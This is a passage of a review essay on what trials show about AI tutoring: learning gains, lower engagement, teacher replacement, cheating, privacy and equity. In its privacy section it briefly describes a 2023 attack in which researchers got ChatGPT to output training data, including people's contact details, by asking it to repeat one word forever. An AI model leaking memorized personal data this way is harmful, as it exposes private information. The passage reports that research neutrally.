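*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial on Eedi, a British mathematics platform, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. When a pupil in the tutoring group answered a question wrongly, the platform randomly opened a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a model Google had trained for teaching. Human tutors supervised LearnLM and checked the messages it wrote.

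Pupils who worked with LearnLM answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a written hint. The 95% interval for the difference between LearnLM and human tutoring runs from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so the evidence favors LearnLM but does not rule out equal performance. On a second attempt at the original question, success rates were almost identical, at 93.0% with LearnLM and 91.2% with a human tutor.

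The supervisors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. They most often intervened to adjust the pace, because pupils grew frustrated when LearnLM kept asking Socratic questions after they had understood. LearnLM also received the likely misconception behind each wrong answer in advance, so the trial tested its ability to teach much more than its ability to notice misconceptions.

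Written feedback after a session can also change how tutors teach. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) analyzed sessions led by 1,030 volunteer tutors preparing students for the SAT, an American college admissions test. The feedback increased tutors' invitations to share ideas, their responses that built on those ideas, and students' spoken reasoning by 8% to 15%. But tutors still did about 90% of the talking.

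### AI tutors in schools and universities

The strongest trial of 2026 tested the effect of giving students access to an AI tutor during ordinary schoolwork. Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years and randomly assigned some grades to use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and withholds answers. Students in the other grades kept their usual instruction, which included other practice software.

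Access to the program raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Oreopoulos and Low found that practice on Khan Academy without AI brings similar gains, so the tutor may have added little. The median student sent the tutor no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy's leaders called the tutor "a non-event" for most students, and in 2026 they redesigned it to start automatically during practice.

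In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found a drop in engagement much like the one in Code in Place. In fall 2025 they randomly assigned 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, with 2,379 students, to teach with or without a tutor based on GPT-4o. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities by 0.90. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests sought information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% asked for feedback on their own work.

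With only 30 instructors, chance differences between classes matter more than one would expect from the number of students. Instructors also knew whether their course had the tutor, which could have affected grading. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was smaller, at 0.29 standard deviations, and the evidence was weaker. Still, two trials with very different students have now found that adding a chatbot to a course can reduce the work students do on the rest of it.

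Results look better where teachers build AI tutoring into lessons. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Teachers were to use Guided Learning, Gemini's tutoring feature, in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The effect of offering the tool was 0.258 standard deviations, roughly a move from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google makes the product and helped run the trial, so an independent replication would be valuable.

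These trials tested quite different things, even though all of them involve AI and tutoring:

| Trial | Who receives the AI's messages | What starts an exchange | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Student | Student opens the chat | Optional exam |
| Wang and colleagues | Human tutor | Tutor clicks a button | Quiz at end of lesson |
| LearnLM and Eedi | Student, after a tutor's approval | A wrong answer | First question on next topic |
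| Oreopoulos and Low | Student | Mostly the student | District mathematics test |
| Liu and colleagues | Student | Student asks a question | Final course grade |

Tutor CoPilot and the Eedi trial measured what AI can contribute once a tutoring conversation has started. The Tennessee, Maryland and Code in Place trials also depended on whether students would start one. Students who need help often do not know what to ask, which may explain much of the difference in results. The choice of measure also affects the results, because it is easier to raise a student's score on the next question than a grade months later.

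An AI tutor can match a human tutor under favorable conditions. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutoring for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, produced equivalent gains, defined as differing by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. How students use the tool also matters. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar topic. Access to AI improved their results on a test taken without it a week later, but the gains faded for those who had the AI write for them. Students chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of that contrast.

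### Speech, images and sign language

In the education section, Bommasani and colleagues imagined a tutor that could connect what students hear, see and read. Its model would convert speech, images, signs and text into vectors in one shared space, where related things would lie close together whatever their form. The model could use those links to teach.

The report's education section gave two examples of comparisons a teacher might make. A sign language teacher might point out that the sign for "morning" looks like the sun rising. A Swahili teacher might warn an English speaker that *nane*, which means eight, sounds like "nine." The Swahili warning is useful because the words sound similar but mean different things, so a model has to keep track of similarity in both sound and meaning. It must also know the learner. The section's imagined student speaks Arabic and could be told that *tisa*,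 the Swahili for nine, comes from Arabic. The section sketched the shared space but did not explain how a model would choose the comparison that helps a particular student.

These examples also don't require a model that can see or hear, because a text-only chatbot can repeat a comparison that a teacher has written down. The 2021 report's other sign language example, telling a learner that "the hand shape you just made" resembles another word, does require a model that can see the learner's hands. A photograph may not be enough, because signs also involve movement and facial expression.

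Some multimodal models differ from the design described in the education section, which represents all inputs in a single space. *On opportunities and challenges of large multimodal foundation models in education*, by Küchemann, Avila and colleagues, describes systems in which a language model connects separate AI tools. Such a system could pass a drawing to one tool and speech to another. The design matters less to a student than whether the tutor reads the drawing correctly.

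In December 2025, Judith Fan, a psychologist at Stanford, said that the most advanced models still struggled with diagrams. Companies have released stronger models since, so her statement is no longer good evidence about the best ones, but progress in other areas does not prove that the problem is solved. Student diagrams are particularly hard. If a physics student leaves out a force, the tutor has to see the diagram as the student drew it, not as it should have been. A fair test would therefore use students' own drawings, including the mistakes, instead of clean textbook figures.

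Most evidence on AI tutoring comes from text. The chats in Code in Place, Tennessee, the Eedi trial and Tutor CoPilot were all typed. Stanford HAI's *Language Models in the Classroom* points out that real tutoring also depends on tone, gestures, gaze and what students write or draw. Wang and colleagues left whiteboards and voices to future work, and Oreopoulos and Low could not say whether voice or vision would have led more students to use Khanmigo.

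No known study shows that an AI tutor's comparisons across speech, images and signs improve learning. Researchers could run a simple trial in which they teach the same signs to two randomly chosen groups, give only one group the model's comparisons, and test both a week later without help. A third group, given comparisons written by an experienced teacher, would show whether the model adds anything that a good textbook could not.

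## Risks to teachers, honest work, privacy and equal access

The education section discusses risks before uses. The authors urge particular care when research starts from what a new technology can do, and give the example of Free Basics, which Facebook launched in 2013 to provide free internet access around the world. They cite United Nations findings that in Myanmar, without proper human moderation, Facebook's efforts accelerated hate speech and incited violence. They then name three risks in education: the removal of teachers, uncertainty about who did the work, and the loss of privacy. Their introduction to these risks adds a fourth, unequal benefit.

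### Removing teachers from the loop

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warns that decision makers might use productivity gains to do without teachers. Students might then have fewer chances to interact with others and develop weaker social and emotional skills, at a time when loneliness was rising among young people.

Burks reports that in September 2026 Piech said AI might add to teaching but "will not replace teachers." He cited two randomized trials that Code in Place had run two years earlier. Ten minutes with a human raised course completion by 10 percentage points in one trial, while access to a chatbot lowered it by 3 points in the other.

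The human figure probably comes from *TeachNow* (2024), by Malik, Woodrow and colleagues, a group that includes Piech. In most online courses, a student who wants help has to ask for it and wait. With TeachNow, a volunteer teacher who has 20 free minutes presses a button, and the system picks a student who is working on an assignment. The student has 30 seconds to accept, and if they decline, the system asks someone else. A student who accepts joins the volunteer on a video call, where both can see and run the student's code.

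The researchers tried the system in a six-week course with about 9,000 students. For two weeks, only a random 35% of students could receive offers. Whenever one of them accepted, the researchers matched that student with others from the remaining 65% who were working on the same assignment at that moment and had made nearly identical progress in the course. Retention was almost 15% higher among students who had a single session than among the matched students.

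This could be the same result Piech described, since a rise from 67% to 77% is both 10 percentage points and about 15%. Other details fit less well. Volunteers gave 12,300 minutes of help in 411 sessions, or about half an hour per session. The researchers followed students for only 15 days after a session, so they measured who was still active, not who finished. The paper appeared in April 2024, which suggests the trial took place in 2023.

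A larger problem is that who could receive an offer was random, but students chose whether to accept, and they accepted only about 24% of offers. Students willing to talk to a stranger about their code may already have been keener on the course. Malik and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the bias to be small, because the two groups were doing equally well before the session. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had picked the comparison students for their equal progress.

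The GPT-4 trial in the same course shows that such comparisons can mislead. Nie and colleagues found that 62.4% of students who used the chat took the exam, against 48.4% of the control group. Comparing those two groups would suggest that the chatbot raised exam participation by 14 percentage points, but the randomized comparison showed that offering it reduced participation. TeachNow's matching should remove some of this bias, but not differences in enthusiasm that have not yet affected a student's progress.

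Piech's chatbot figure is harder to trace. It does not match the falls of more than 4 points in exam participation and homework completion in the GPT-4 trial. Attendance at the weekly small-group class fell by about 3 points, but attendance is not completion, and the fall was not significant after correction. That trial also ran in 2023. A likelier source is a separate trial that Sierra Wang, a doctoral student in Piech's lab, was planning in February 2024. A poster, *Chatbot Extravaganza!* (Wang, 2024), describes four groups:

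- students with no chatbot
- students with a basic chatbot, instructed not to reveal answers
- students with a chatbot that draws on course materials and the student's own history
- students who share one chatbot and can all read its replies

The date fits, and Wang planned to measure whether students completed their lessons and assignments. But no published results are known, and Piech's January 2025 publication list includes no paper reporting them. Without a paper, nobody outside the team can tell how uncertain the 3-point drop is.

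Even if both figures are right, they measure different things. The 10 points are the effect on students who met a human, while the 3 points are the average effect across everyone given access. If 24% of students accept a session and each gains 10 points, the average gain across everyone offered one is 0.24 × 10 = 2.4 points. The human also started the conversation, whereas a chatbot usually waits for the student. Software can do better when it starts the conversation. In a university trial reported in *Let's Chat* (2022), messages from a simple, non-generative chatbot raised students' final grades and their use of tutoring. A fair comparison would show students the same pop-up and randomly assign each one a human or an AI tutor.

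The case for keeping humans is stronger for motivating students than for explaining material to them. In the Eedi trial, a supervised AI tutor did at least as well as human tutors, which suggests that software can explain mathematics to pupils who are already in a conversation, but getting them to start one is harder. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomized trials in which elementary students used an AI literacy program either alone or with an adult, whose role was to keep them engaged rather than to teach. Nearly half of the students left alone never used the program, even though their schools had set aside time for it. The adults raised engagement by 71% to 80%, but usage remained low because the baseline was only two to five minutes a week among students who used the program at all.

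Students may also value encouragement more when they believe it comes from a person. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 programming students two typed tutoring sessions. They told the students that one tutor was human and the other was AI, but the same human wrote the replies in both. Students found the feedback about equally useful, yet many doubted that an AI could care about them, and some found its praise artificial. Some students also became anxious about making mistakes or asking too many questions when they believed the tutor was human. The sample was small, and none of the differences in ratings was significant after correction.

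It is unclear whether enough people would teach. Only 102 of the 600 volunteers tried TeachNow, and they reached 375 students, about 4% of the course. Piech is optimistic, and told Burks that close to a billion people might be willing to teach for ten hours a year. The trial gives him some support, because most volunteers went offline instead of doing other teaching when the system failed to find them a student. TeachNow was therefore using time that the course would otherwise have lost.

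Trials that measure learning can't directly test Piech's prediction, because it concerns what schools will do. A school that is short of money might replace teachers with software that teaches worse, or hire cheaper people and give them software. Tutor CoPilot particularly helped less experienced tutors, which is good for their students but could weaken the case for paying for experience.

The productivity gain that worried the authors is uncertain. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn't Optional in the Classroom* describes a study of seven mathematics teachers who used ChatGPT to fit word problems to their students' interests. The teachers had to keep correcting its output, and this work had not shrunk after three years and some training. Seven teachers are too few to generalize from, but their experience differs sharply from that of one teacher who reported that Code.org's tool halved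 grading time.

### Honest work and learning to code

The second risk in the Education Section was that teachers would no longer know how much of an assignment a student had done. GitHub had just released Copilot, an assistant that writes code, and the section warned that Copilot or its successors might easily solve beginners' exercises. The section said this could undermine learning, but noted that calculators and Google Translate now coexist with ordinary teaching.

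The warning was too narrow because it covered only beginners. *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework assignments* (2026), by Christian Kästner, describes an advanced course on building software around machine learning. Around 2021, GPT-3 could already pass the course's reading quizzes without seeing the assigned papers. Five years later, AI agents could do every assignment. Kästner no longer uses work done at home to test understanding, and relies on exams, video demonstrations and conversations with teaching assistants. Kästner concedes that some of these changes go against the evidence on good teaching.

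Surveys suggest that the share of students who cheat has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. In Stanford Graduate School of Education's *AI and the future of human learning* (2025), Denise Pope, a senior lecturer there, describes surveys by Challenge Success, an organization that works with schools. Before ChatGPT, between 70% and 80% of students reported some form of cheating. Later surveys at the same schools found about the same rate, though many more students were using AI to cheat.

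The survey results are reasonable evidence against a surge in the number of students who cheat, but weak evidence about how much each one cheats. The survey lists many offenses, including copying homework and working with a friend against instructions. A student who once copied a worksheet counts the same as one who has a chatbot write every essay. With rates already so high, the surveys could miss a large change in how much work students do themselves.

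Early evidence on whether AI assistance harms beginners was encouraging. Henley describes a trial of Codex, the OpenAI model behind the original Copilot, with people new to programming. A week after the training, those who had used Codex scored 59% on coding tasks and 44% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 50% and 35% for those who had not.

Later trials found that AI assistance can harm learning. In the high school experiment that Oreopoulos and Low describe, unrestricted access to GPT-4 lowered results on the unassisted exam by 17%, according to *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Alex Tamkin, one of the education section's authors, and Judy Hanwen Shen randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant understood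 the library less well afterward and, on average, did not work significantly faster. Some ways of using the assistant, in which programmers kept thinking about the problem, preserved learning. This finding is less certain than the main result because participants chose how to use the assistant.

The results are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on which part of the work a student hands over. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information, which may explain why their essay-writing students learned more. The authors' comparison with calculators holds for that kind of help, but not when students hand over everything. In Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026), Stanford education researcher Guilherme Lichand says that someone who delegates a task completely and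 never thinks about it learns nothing.

Piech's answer is Code in Place X, a faster version of the course that was taking applications in September 2026. Students may use AI however they like in assignments, but each week they must attend a small class and answer their volunteer teacher's questions live. Wang, who teaches the course with a colleague, told Burks that they are "betting" that the ability to talk about technical things will last even when AI writes much of the code. The format makes it harder for students to submit work they don't understand. However, volunteers must judge understanding on the spot, and a trial would be needed to show whether different volunteers reach the same verdict. The psychologist Judith Fan has tried something similar in a statistics course, with weekly oral exams on a question drawn at random from a quiz the student has already taken.

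Piech had also worried that people would stop wanting to learn to code. He recalled in 2025 that his team had prepared for a smaller Code in Place when generative AI arrived. Instead, applications doubled to 71,000. The figure shows that news about AI and programming jobs did not put everyone off, but it is weaker evidence about demand in general, because Code in Place is free and well known, and applicants don't have to finish it.

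### Privacy and training data

The education section bases its discussion of privacy on two American laws. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) requires schools that receive federal education money to get written consent, with some exceptions, before they disclose records that identify a student. A parent gives this consent until the student turns 18 or enters college. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information online from a child under 13.

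The education section notes that FERPA could limit the sharing of student work for training and testing models. This creates a conflict within the proposal, because the records most useful for noticing what students misunderstand, their mistakes together with teachers' comments, are also among the most private. Removing names helps, but an essay about a student's family can still identify the student.

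In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission amended its COPPA rule to require separate parental consent before a company shares a child's information with others, unless the service cannot work without sharing it. The commission stated that training AI does not meet that exception. Companies had until April 2026 to comply. The change lets parents refuse to have their child's data shared for AI training without giving up the service, but it does not protect students who are 13 or older.

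The education section also left open whether a trained model could leak private data. In 2023, Milad Nasr, whose earlier work the section had cited, and other researchers showed that ChatGPT could. They got it to output parts of its training data, including people's contact details, by asking it to repeat one word forever. They did not measure the risk to an ordinary student, whose essay may appear in the training data once or not at all. Models reproduce text more readily when it appears many times in their training data.

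Many schools and researchers now adapt models by giving them instructions, so a student's work often reaches the model as input and never becomes training data. The practical privacy questions are then how long the company keeps the conversation and what else it does with it. Teachers' efforts to check for honest work can add to these records. EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence* discusses reading what students type to AI to see how they reason. That could help a teacher find a misconception, but students may also tell a chatbot things they would not tell a teacher. Human help also creates records. For example, TeachNow recorded every session, with the participants' consent.

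### Who benefits

The education section raises three concerns about bias. Small biases in training data can be hard to trace but can affect who gets a good education. A system that learns from data it helped create can reinforce its own decisions. Researchers may also choose to build tools for some students and not others. The section sums up many of these issues in the question "who benefits?"

Equipment still limits who can use AI. Sofia Gonzalez, who teaches English at an Illinois high school that receives federal money for low-income students, told EdSurge that her school has four-year-old computers and an internet connection that can fail mid-lesson. TeachNow, which offered human help online, also needed a stable connection for video, and its text-only sessions were less successful.

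Students also get unequal guidance on using AI. Pope said about 80% of high school students use AI for academic work, while about 30% of teachers use it. She said students often find the rules confusing, since a teacher may ban AI but allow Google, which now shows AI answers to searches. Students with knowledgeable parents or teachers can learn to use the tools well, while others have to work it out alone.

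Among students who have access, a tool's design may affect who gains most. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned high school students in a Python course in Taipei to two groups. Both groups had the same lessons and chatbot, and differed only in the order of the practice problems, which adapted to the student in one group. According to AEI's *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam taken without AI. Beginners gained most, and students at lower-tier schools gained more than those at elite ones. Students in the adaptive group did not solve more problems, but they spent longer on them and had better exchanges with the chatbot.

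In the Codex trial, by contrast, students who had scored in the top half on an earlier test had a clear advantage with Codex, scoring 74% against 60% without it. A plausible explanation is that stronger students know what to ask for and can judge the answer, while a system that chooses the next problem does part of that work for weaker students. But the two trials differ in too many other ways to establish this. The Taipei trial also cannot show whether AI narrows the gap between students who have it and those who do not, because everyone in it had the chatbot.

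Some other results favor students with fewer advantages. Offering GPT-4 in Code in Place seemed to help students from the poorest countries, though the evidence is weak. In *Let's Chat*, the effects were similar for most groups, but women in a microeconomics course who received the messages earned final grades seven percentage points higher than women who did not. Piech's teaching model is also reaching community college students. Stanford Digital Education's *Foothill College and Stanford create online class on computer coding for community colleges* describes an introductory course built on Code in Place's platform and its use of human teachers.

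These trials compare average results for different groups, so they would reveal a large inequality but not the small, hidden biases that the authors described first. Researchers could look for those biases by giving a tutor identical answers from imaginary students who differ only in name or dialect and checking whether its feedback changes.

### Harms the authors did not foresee

The education section warns about students who lose their teacher or rely on a model, but it does not consider teachers who stay in the classroom and use AI to save time. In *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (July 2026), Barshay reported on one of the first randomized trials of AI in teaching. The trial found that teachers' use of AI can undermine learning. Students felt less motivated and described the AI-assisted classes as less interesting, less enjoyable and less important.

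The section also does not mention that offering AI could put students off a course, as offering GPT-4 did in Code in Place. Its concern is that students would use a model too much. When Nie and colleagues announced the chat, they told students that GPT-4 could make programming easier but warned that it might harm their learning. A trial that varied the wording of the announcement could show whether either message drove students away.
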